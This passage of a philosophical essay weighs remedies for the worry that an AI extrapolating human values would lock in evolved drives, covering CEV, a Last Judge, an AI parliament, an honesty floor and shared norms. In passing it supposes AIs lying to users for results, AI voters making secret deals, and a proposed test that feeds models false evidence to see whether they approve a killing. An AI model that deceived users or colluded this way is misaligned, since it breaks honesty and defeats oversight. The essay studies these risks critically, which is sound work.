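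Bostrom also mentions that people might adapt to modern conditions by developing a direct desire for descendants. They might instead develop an instinctive dislike of birth control, or a culture that favours large families. He cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women had nine children on average. They saw high fertility as a divine blessing, which is different from wanting to maximise their descendants. Hanson's prediction requires the direct goal to outperform substitutes such as this religious belief. That seems most likely if conditions keep changing so much that the substitutes stop working.

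One commenter objected that cultures have varied more widely than genes and changed much faster. Hanson's argument covers culture too. If someone makes the colour purple popular, but the other habits that led them to promote it die out, he expects purple to decline as well. His argument is less convincing for ideas that pass easily between groups. A liking for small families can spread among people whose parents had large ones, and it could persist for a long time if new people kept adopting it.

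Hanson sees no way out except to stop evolution, or slow it to a crawl. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until that civilisation met aliens who had kept expanding. He also fears that a civilisation that stood still would slowly rot, and doesn't think the result would be worth it.

In an added note, he allows that evolution might have several stable outcomes, in some of which maximising reproduction might also serve other values. Bostrom hopes a singleton could arrange something like this. Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain such an arrangement for long, but Bostrom thinks a singleton could permit experiments and step in if they turned out badly.

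### Would evolution find better values?

Some critics of CEV fear the opposite. They have argued in forum debates that our present values are only a beginning, and that an AI devoted to them would prevent better ones from evolving. If trilobites had built an AI to pursue trilobite values hundreds of millions of years ago, human values would never have appeared.

CEV's defenders ask what "better" means here. Suppose one future has a world government that limits births and another does not, and different values evolve in each. To say which values are better, the critics need a standard of their own. If they would still hold that standard after reflection, CEV is supposed to take it into account. It should also count the wishes of anyone who values the emergence of new values for its own sake. One defender added that if even a wise and open-minded civilisation could not find the best futures,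 relying on luck would be like buying lottery tickets instead of investing.

The defenders are right that the critics need a standard, but people can reasonably suspect that their own standards are mistaken without knowing how. Yudkowsky shared this worry and wanted the AI to discover which of our ordinary practices we would later see as crimes, as people now see slavery. He also allowed that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each stable by its own standards. CEV could then settle on values that satisfied everyone in the model and miss others they would have found equally satisfying. Dai suggests that for now we aim to preserve our ability to do the best thing eventually, which doesn't require us to know yet what it is.

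Evolution is a poor way to look for better values, because it keeps whatever spreads. Caleiro discussed having programmers let artificial creatures evolve until they behave morally and then give them great power. Cooperation can evolve among creatures that meet repeatedly, because one may be kind in the hope of kindness in return. But Caleiro thought a sophisticated moral agent would also need an abstract idea of morality, which would be safer to build in from the start. An AI could instead study how values might evolve and show people the results, without using selection to choose among those values.

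### When the AI knows exactly what people want

Suppose an AI extrapolates people's wishes perfectly and finds that they want art, friendship and leisure. It may still lack the power to bring these about. If it has a rival whose resources grow faster because the rival spends nothing on art or leisure, it has to choose between serving people and keeping up, and either way people lose some of what they want.

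A head start would help the AI only if it used the time to stop the rival. If the AI begins with 99% of all resources and the rival has the 2% advantage from the growth example, the rival will catch up after about 232 rounds. The AI could stop it long before then, but might hesitate if people disagreed about whether it should.

An AI without rivals could still lose control to the population it serves. In Yudkowsky's picture of a pleasant world, the AI sets a few background rules and lets people run their own lives. The woman who wants eight children for the farm would object to a limit on births, and uploads might object to a limit on copying. If the AI therefore set no limits on reproduction, the fastest-growing type would gradually take over.

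Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead and change the rules before people came to regret them, and he made this easier by requiring less agreement to prevent a future than to bring one about. That could work if the AI acted while most people still cared about art and leisure. But if it waited and kept consulting whoever was alive, by generation 464, 99% of the people it consulted would belong to the faster type, and they might strongly agree that nothing had gone wrong.

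## Whether better extrapolation avoids the failure

Most proposed remedies act before selection has changed people, while they still hold the wishes that the AI could lose. It could lose them when it looks for agreement between people, when it chooses what to read in a mind, when it predicts how reflection would change someone, or when faster-growing agents take over. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

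### Reflecting before seeking agreement

CEV already has people reflect before the AI compares their wishes. Yudkowsky suggested taking this reflection far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree, as long as their more distant selves don't object. Suppose the believer, the artist and the conservationist give unrestricted art a total score of −2 after a month's thought, 5 after ten years and 12 after a thousand, by which time their present selves could not follow their reasons. Under his rule, the AI should protect art because of the ten-year score and give the thousand-year score little weight. But if the thousand-year selves were horrified by the plan, the AI should hold back.

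This helps when people disagree because some of them are mistaken. But it also lets the AI adjust the amount of reflection until people agree, and a wide enough search would find agreement by accident. If each setting had an independent 10% chance of producing a spurious agreement, the AI would have a 19% chance of finding at least one after trying two settings and an 88% chance after trying twenty. This is a good reason to limit the search to a few settings, as Yudkowsky intended.

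The AI could also produce agreement by misreading words. *Troubles with CEV Part2* imagines three Catholics, a Muslim and two atheists who all use the word "god". If the AI takes the word to mean "whatever matters most", all six might agree that people should honour god, although the atheists didn't mean that. A commenter replied that an AI with enough data on each person would notice the mistake, because other things that person had said would no longer make sense. That seems right for "god", but subtler mistakes might escape notice. The AI could take "a good family life" to mean having children, and then conclude that nearly everyone wants children.

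### Asking which desires should count

CEV also takes into account which of their desires people want counted. The watch buyer might exclude his wish for admiration and keep his love of craft. The woman who wants eight children for the farm might include her wish for a large family because it is part of a life she endorses. A fixed list of unworthy drives would exclude her wish because it concerns reproduction.

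This remedy addresses the problem of what to read in a mind more directly than the others do, because a drive no longer counts just for being strong. It does much less about disagreement, since removing the desires people disown doesn't make them agree about the ones they keep. It could even make the result poorer. In the earlier example, the score for status falls from 14 to 5 if the artist and the conservationist both exclude it. Religious law, art and wilderness still score zero, so the AI is left with food, safety, children and a little status.

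The answer also depends on which version of the person the AI asks. Yudkowsky pointed out that some versions of the question are circular, since you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. But an AI can ask what someone would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then put the same question to that wiser person. Yudkowsky thought the answers could settle after several rounds, but they might also keep changing. The watch buyer could exclude admiration in one round, allow it in the next after deciding it does no harm, and then exclude it again.

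### Letting the first procedure replace itself

Under CEV, humanity can choose what should replace CEV, whether that is a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or something else. People who saw that adding up scores had left them with food and babies could ask for a different rule.

The first procedure still has to model people well enough to find out what successor they would choose. Yudkowsky gave a hopeless example, a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves. Its choice of successor would presumably have nothing to do with what Fred wants. A less obvious mistake could survive in the same way. If the AI believes that the watch buyer cares only about admiration, the improved buyer in its model will ask for a successor that provides admiration. Self-replacement can correct a bad voting rule, because the people in the model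 can see what is wrong with it, but it is much less likely to correct a mistake in how those people are modeled.

Timing is also difficult. *Troubles with CEV Part2* asks what happens if the procedure runs out of time or computing power before it has a mature successor. It also cites Vincent Wiegel's argument, from his work on artificial moral agents, that goals need "a certain stickiness" because an agent that is always revising them may never decide anything.

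Rules that are hard to repeal could help against selection. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor would include a bill of rights, perhaps one that people could never remove. If people permanently limited copying while most of them still cared about art and leisure, the faster-growing type could not repeal the limit after becoming the majority. But later generations could not repeal it either, even if they had good reasons to. Yudkowsky refused to write such rights into the first procedure because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. If each right had an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten were correct would be less than 3%.

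### Stopping when wishes are too chaotic

If people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky's AI stops instead of guessing. This could prevent it from falling back on hunger and fear just because they are easy to predict. But the failure Caleiro describes can happen without triggering that stop, because people's wishes for food, safety and healthy children may be clear, stable and consistent.

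An alarm for this failure would have to measure what people lose. In the earlier example, each person would lose the 9 points for their strongest wish if the AI served only the drives. A rule that stopped the AI whenever people lost their strongest wish would catch this.

The alarm would also stop the AI from helping Fred, whose strongest current wish may be to kill Steve. The designers could count only the losses that people would still regret after reflection, but then the alarm would depend on the extrapolation it is supposed to check. Stopping also always carries the risk that someone less careful will build a different AI.

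### A Last Judge

A human inspector would provide a more independent check. Yudkowsky suggested choosing this inspector, the Last Judge, for their tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge could catch the failure whatever its cause, since a future of only feeding and breeding would probably look bleak to anyone the programmers chose.

But good futures may look terrible too. Yudkowsky thought something about the future was certain to horrify us, because things will get better in ways we are not ready for. In one of his hard cases, an AI that extrapolated each baby's wishes separately might find no wish to become a human adult, since that expectation comes from genes and parents rather than the baby's mind. It might then help the baby grow into something else. The judge would see grieving parents, read sophisticated philosophical arguments for what had happened to their children, and have to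 decide whether to shut the AI down.

Some invented numbers show how much a judge might help. Suppose 10% of the outcomes that reach the judge are failures, and the judge rejects 90% of those but also 40% of the good outcomes, because they look strange. Out of 1,000 outcomes, the judge approves 540 good ones and 10 failures, so the share of failures among approved outcomes falls from 10% to about 2%. But the judge also rejects 360 good outcomes along with 90 failures, so four out of five rejections are mistakes, and each mistake leaves humanity without the AI's help.

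A judge could also miss a slow takeover. In the growth example from the previous section, the faster type makes up only 7% of the population after 100 generations but 97% after 400. The world might still look fine at generation 100, so the judge would have to look much further ahead and trust the AI's forecast.

Yudkowsky allowed programmers to switch the AI off before the final decision, but not to steer it towards a result they liked. If they rejected an outcome, they could start again with another design, though he suggested a limit of about three tries. Without a limit, they could keep rejecting outcomes until they got the future they wanted. Choosing one outcome from three gives the programmers log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing from sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

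### Kinder or wiser people

If the first design failed, Yudkowsky was willing to consider extrapolating an idealised human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He didn't want to push the first design this way, because if other people share the designer's preference for compassion, it should emerge from extrapolating their wishes to be better people.

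He worried about what would happen if most people didn't share it. They might accept a rule that anyone can do anything with their own computers, even create and torture innocent beings, because they would lose nothing by it. A push towards compassion might prevent this.

Such a push would do less to prevent Caleiro's failure. A very compassionate AI could still believe that people need only food, safety and children, and would then make sure that everyone had them. Compassion affects how much the AI cares about people, but the AI also needs to know what is good for them. Yudkowsky's own objection was that such changes add complexity and may exclude something that makes more sense than the designer realises.

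The designers might instead choose better people to extrapolate. *Troubles with CEV Part2* discusses a forum contributor's suggestion to use only Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. The contributor, Phlebas, thought this choice would be politically neutral and would select people of outstanding character and intellect. It would also be quicker than extrapolating all of humanity. In Caleiro's example, an AI that had studied only Jewish people would struggle to predict what Arabs would want after reflection, and covering everyone multiplies this difficulty. Phlebas argued that every delay gives unscrupulous programmers more time to build something worse.

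A smaller and more similar group would probably agree on more. Nobel winners might all value learning, so an AI looking for what they share could find more than ancestral drives. But that agreement would come from leaving out people who disagree, including the woman on the farm and most people who put obedience and family duty first. Winning a Nobel Prize is also some evidence of intellect but rather little of character, especially if the group excludes Peace Prize winners. An AI that can't distinguish a love of physics from a love of being admired for physics would have the same problem with laureates as with the watch buyer.

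A milder version would include everyone but give more weight to the wise and kind. Yudkowsky strongly disliked this too. He argued that if programmers define wisdom, they take over the world by proxy, and if everyone votes on the definition, the AI has to extrapolate everyone anyway. He added that if our best people are not good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and in that case we could extrapolate everybody.

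### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad's parliament requires broad agreement among different AIs by having them vote on each action. The hope is that an evolutionary debunking argument that misleads one member will not persuade another.

Dale and Saad illustrate this with three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. One plays a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, another a deontologist, who thinks some actions are wrong even when they do more good, and the third a defender of common-sense morality. A tester gives them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The three then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The victim is fictional, but the AIs don't know that. A single vote against prevents the killing. Dale and Saad propose the test but report no results.

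If each of the parliament's three members independently had a 20% chance of accepting a bad argument, all three would accept it only 0.8% of the time. But copies of one model probably share weaknesses. If 10% of bad arguments fooled every copy, and each copy still had an independent 20% chance of accepting any of the others, all three would accept a bad argument about 10.7% of the time. Dale and Saad therefore want real differences between the members, such as different training data. They also suggest making members vote without conferring, to prevent groupthink and secret deals.

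Requiring agreement makes the parliament slow to do good as well. If each member independently approves a good action 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, but ten will only 35% of the time. Dale and Saad accept this slowness where inaction is safe and people can correct it later by changing the members. They acknowledge that a parliament is less suitable for driving on a motorway, where doing nothing can be fatal. It might also do badly against a rival that acts without voting.

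The parliament would give some protection against reflection that discards values too easily. If someone argued that love of music is only a leftover from courtship, one unconvinced member could stop the AI from acting on that conclusion. But if every member had learned about people from what they click on, they might all wrongly believe that people want status more than anything else, so none would object.

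### A floor that preferences cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should not simply follow human preferences, because evolution and culture shaped our values for short-term survival and tribal loyalty in small groups. They want every AI to meet a fixed minimum standard, or floor. The AI should aim to be competent, which means solving the user's actual problem, while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to people's values. For example, advice about old age can take account of whether families in a culture expect to look after their parents.

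Each part of the floor can be checked without appealing to popularity. People can test accuracy against the facts, competence against results, and honesty by comparing how confident the AI sounds with the probabilities it has calculated. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone. Kazeev and Phan describe these four qualities as necessary for achieving almost any set of goals, so the floor sets an objective standard for means without prescribing ends.

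The floor is strictest about honesty. Suppose a runner will train harder if an AI tells her, falsely, that she is certain to finish a marathon. An AI that cared only about results would learn to lie to her. The floor lets an AI choose what to emphasise but forbids it from saying anything it believes to be false. But an AI following CEV would lie if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve.

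This would rule out giving someone a false memory of raising a child, but not giving her real children without end. An AI could give her those children competently, truthfully and within the law. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as competence, and that people should settle contested goals by weighing values. If the AI has misunderstood her goal, a commitment to competence will only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

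The floor also seems to need more than its four parts. Kazeev and Phan use the physical punishment of children as an example of a common preference that AI should not support, but they also report that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accurate information can show that hitting harms children, but someone still has to judge that the harm matters more than what the parents want.

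An older objection, from Caleiro's *Troubles with CEV Part2*, is that an AI could obey any particular set of rules and still destroy everything that matters in "trillions of subtle ways". He preferred a hybrid that learns moral behaviour through training and also follows ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The learned part could cover cases the rules miss, but it would also inherit any mistakes in the behaviour and feedback used to train it.

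Competition could lower the minimum standard itself, because a successful assistant can be only as honest as its users will tolerate. Kazeev and Phan concede that people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. They therefore accept a standard of honesty somewhat higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute, and hope that better institutions will let developers raise it.

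### Good lives without a common goal

Constraints specify what an AI should avoid, but not what it should help people achieve. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should support human flourishing as well as remain safe. They take flourishing to include physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, purpose, good character and close relationships. An AI that supplied only food, safety and babies would do well on some of these and badly on others, so the proposal gives it a reason to do more. The proposal also doesn't require everyone to want the same kind of life.

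To avoid imposing their own ideal, Laukkonen and colleagues want people and communities to decide what the AI should help them with. If the watch buyer asks it to help him care less about admiration, it can remind him of that request when he is about to buy another famous watch. It would be paternalistic for the AI to decide for him that he should care less, even if it was right about him.

But people may also choose an AI that does what they ask, and someone who can't stop scrolling through a feed might choose the AI that gives him new posts fastest. That AI would again treat his behaviour as evidence of what he wants. The proposal is a research programme with little direct evidence so far. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that aiming at flourishing would also prevent problems such as flattery, partly because positive psychology, which studies what makes lives go well, has reduced symptoms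 in psychiatric patients. But language models are very different from patients, so that result may not carry over.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* goes further and denies that humanity shares a hidden goal. It therefore argues that a morality capable of pleasing everyone would have to be thin, if it existed at all, which is close to Caleiro's worry about the onion. It asks instead how people who disagree can live together. Societies already manage this with manners, laws, courts and legislatures, and an AI could help those institutions work.

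The believer and the artist would then not need to share a wish. They might agree that she can show her paintings in a gallery but not opposite his place of worship, and he could appeal to a court if she broke the agreement. Nobody would have to strip away his faith or her art. The AI would also have to make sure that people who lose such disputes still have reasons to take part in society.

The paper is less fair to CEV. It discusses a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, about to build a superintelligence, consider what advice they would give an atheist in their position. According to the paper, the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's version, they agree at most on a procedure, which the programmers still expect to lead everyone to Islam. He wrote that he did not know whether such projects would have anything left to fight over.

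Living together by shared norms has its own problems. The paper acknowledges that people once considered slavery appropriate, and cites research showing that women do more of the necessary but unrewarding tasks at work. An AI that helped everyone follow existing norms might help preserve norms like these, whereas CEV is at least meant to identify practices we would later condemn.

The approach also relies partly on selection. The paper suggests that cooperative norms became common because cultural evolution favoured societies that had them, and it proposes that communities experiment so that successful norms can spread. Sometimes a norm spreads because people see that it makes life better. But a norm of having eight children and never leaving the community could also spread, simply because it produces more people who follow it.

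### Whose tastes decide

All of these remedies depend on someone's view of what is worth keeping. Caleiro listed dancing, singing and getting jokes among the things that unrestrained selection might destroy. A critic could say that this list reflects his background as someone who writes on philosophy forums, and that the woman on the farm would give a different one. The critic could add that selection shaped his love of jokes as surely as it shaped her love of children. If an evolved origin is a reason to distrust a motive, it is also a reason to distrust the judgment of whoever decides which motives to keep.

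A standard can come from evolution without having reproduction as its aim, which answers the point about origins. A company may make tape measures purely for profit, but they still measure length. Similarly, a sense of fairness may have spread because it helped our ancestors keep allies, but someone who uses it to divide a cake is thinking about the slices, not about having descendants. Yudkowsky made a related point when he wrote that every moral statement has a physical explanation, and that having one doesn't devalue the statement.

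This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can criticise evolved drives without contradicting themselves. A woman on the pill can judge her longing for another baby against her plans, her partner's wishes and her sense of what she owes the child she has. Selection shaped her ability to make these judgements, but they aren't judgements about fitness.

The reply doesn't show that any particular standard is a good one. Disgust at outsiders may also have evolved, and it doesn't aim at reproduction either. The reply also doesn't settle whether an AI should use Caleiro's list or the farmer's. To choose between them, the designers need a rule that doesn't simply favour people like themselves.

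In a thought experiment, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a terrible mistake, and then tried to follow the same advice himself. A rule such as "ignore the wish for status and the wish for many children" does badly on this test, because programmers with other tastes could just as easily write "ignore the wish to paint". A rule to leave out whatever desires each person would disown does better, because the designers don't choose which ones to exclude.

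Even this rule is not entirely neutral. Someone who believes that God or his elders should decide which desires are good may not think his own judgement should settle the matter. The rule can partly accommodate him, since he could ask the AI to include only the desires his elders approve of. But the AI would be obeying the elders because he had chosen them, and he might think he has no right to choose.

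Designers can therefore reduce the influence of their tastes but can't eliminate it. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Kazeev and Phan also grant that any defence of their floor comes from within a tradition. But a designer who lets each person say which of their own desires count decides much less for them than one who writes the list, and that difference matters, particularly for the woman on the farm.

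### How the remedies compare

The entries below are judgements about how far each remedy would keep ancestral drives or selection from determining the result. "Starting point" means the AI's choice of what to read in a mind.

| Remedy | Agreement | Starting point | Reflection | Selection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect before seeking agreement | Partly | No | No | No | The AI may find agreement that isn't real |
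| Include only desires people want included | Little | Mostly | Partly | No | The answer depends on which version of a person the AI asks |
| Let the procedure replace itself | Partly | Little | Little | Partly, if people fix good rules early | Early mistakes may become permanent |
| Stop when wishes are chaotic | No | No | Partly | No | People lose the AI's help |
| Last Judge | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only with a reliable long-range forecast | The judge may reject good futures |
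| Push towards compassion | Little | Little | Little | No | Designers choose which emotions count |
| Extrapolate only Nobel winners | Partly | No | No | Perhaps, by saving time | Almost everyone loses their say |
| Parliament of AIs | No | No | Partly | No | It may fail to act when it should |
| Fixed floor | No | Partly | Little | No | It leaves open what people should aim for |
| Support for flourishing | Partly | Partly | Little | No | It risks paternalism, or serving impulses |
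| Shared norms without a common goal | Mostly | Little | Little | No | It may preserve bad norms |
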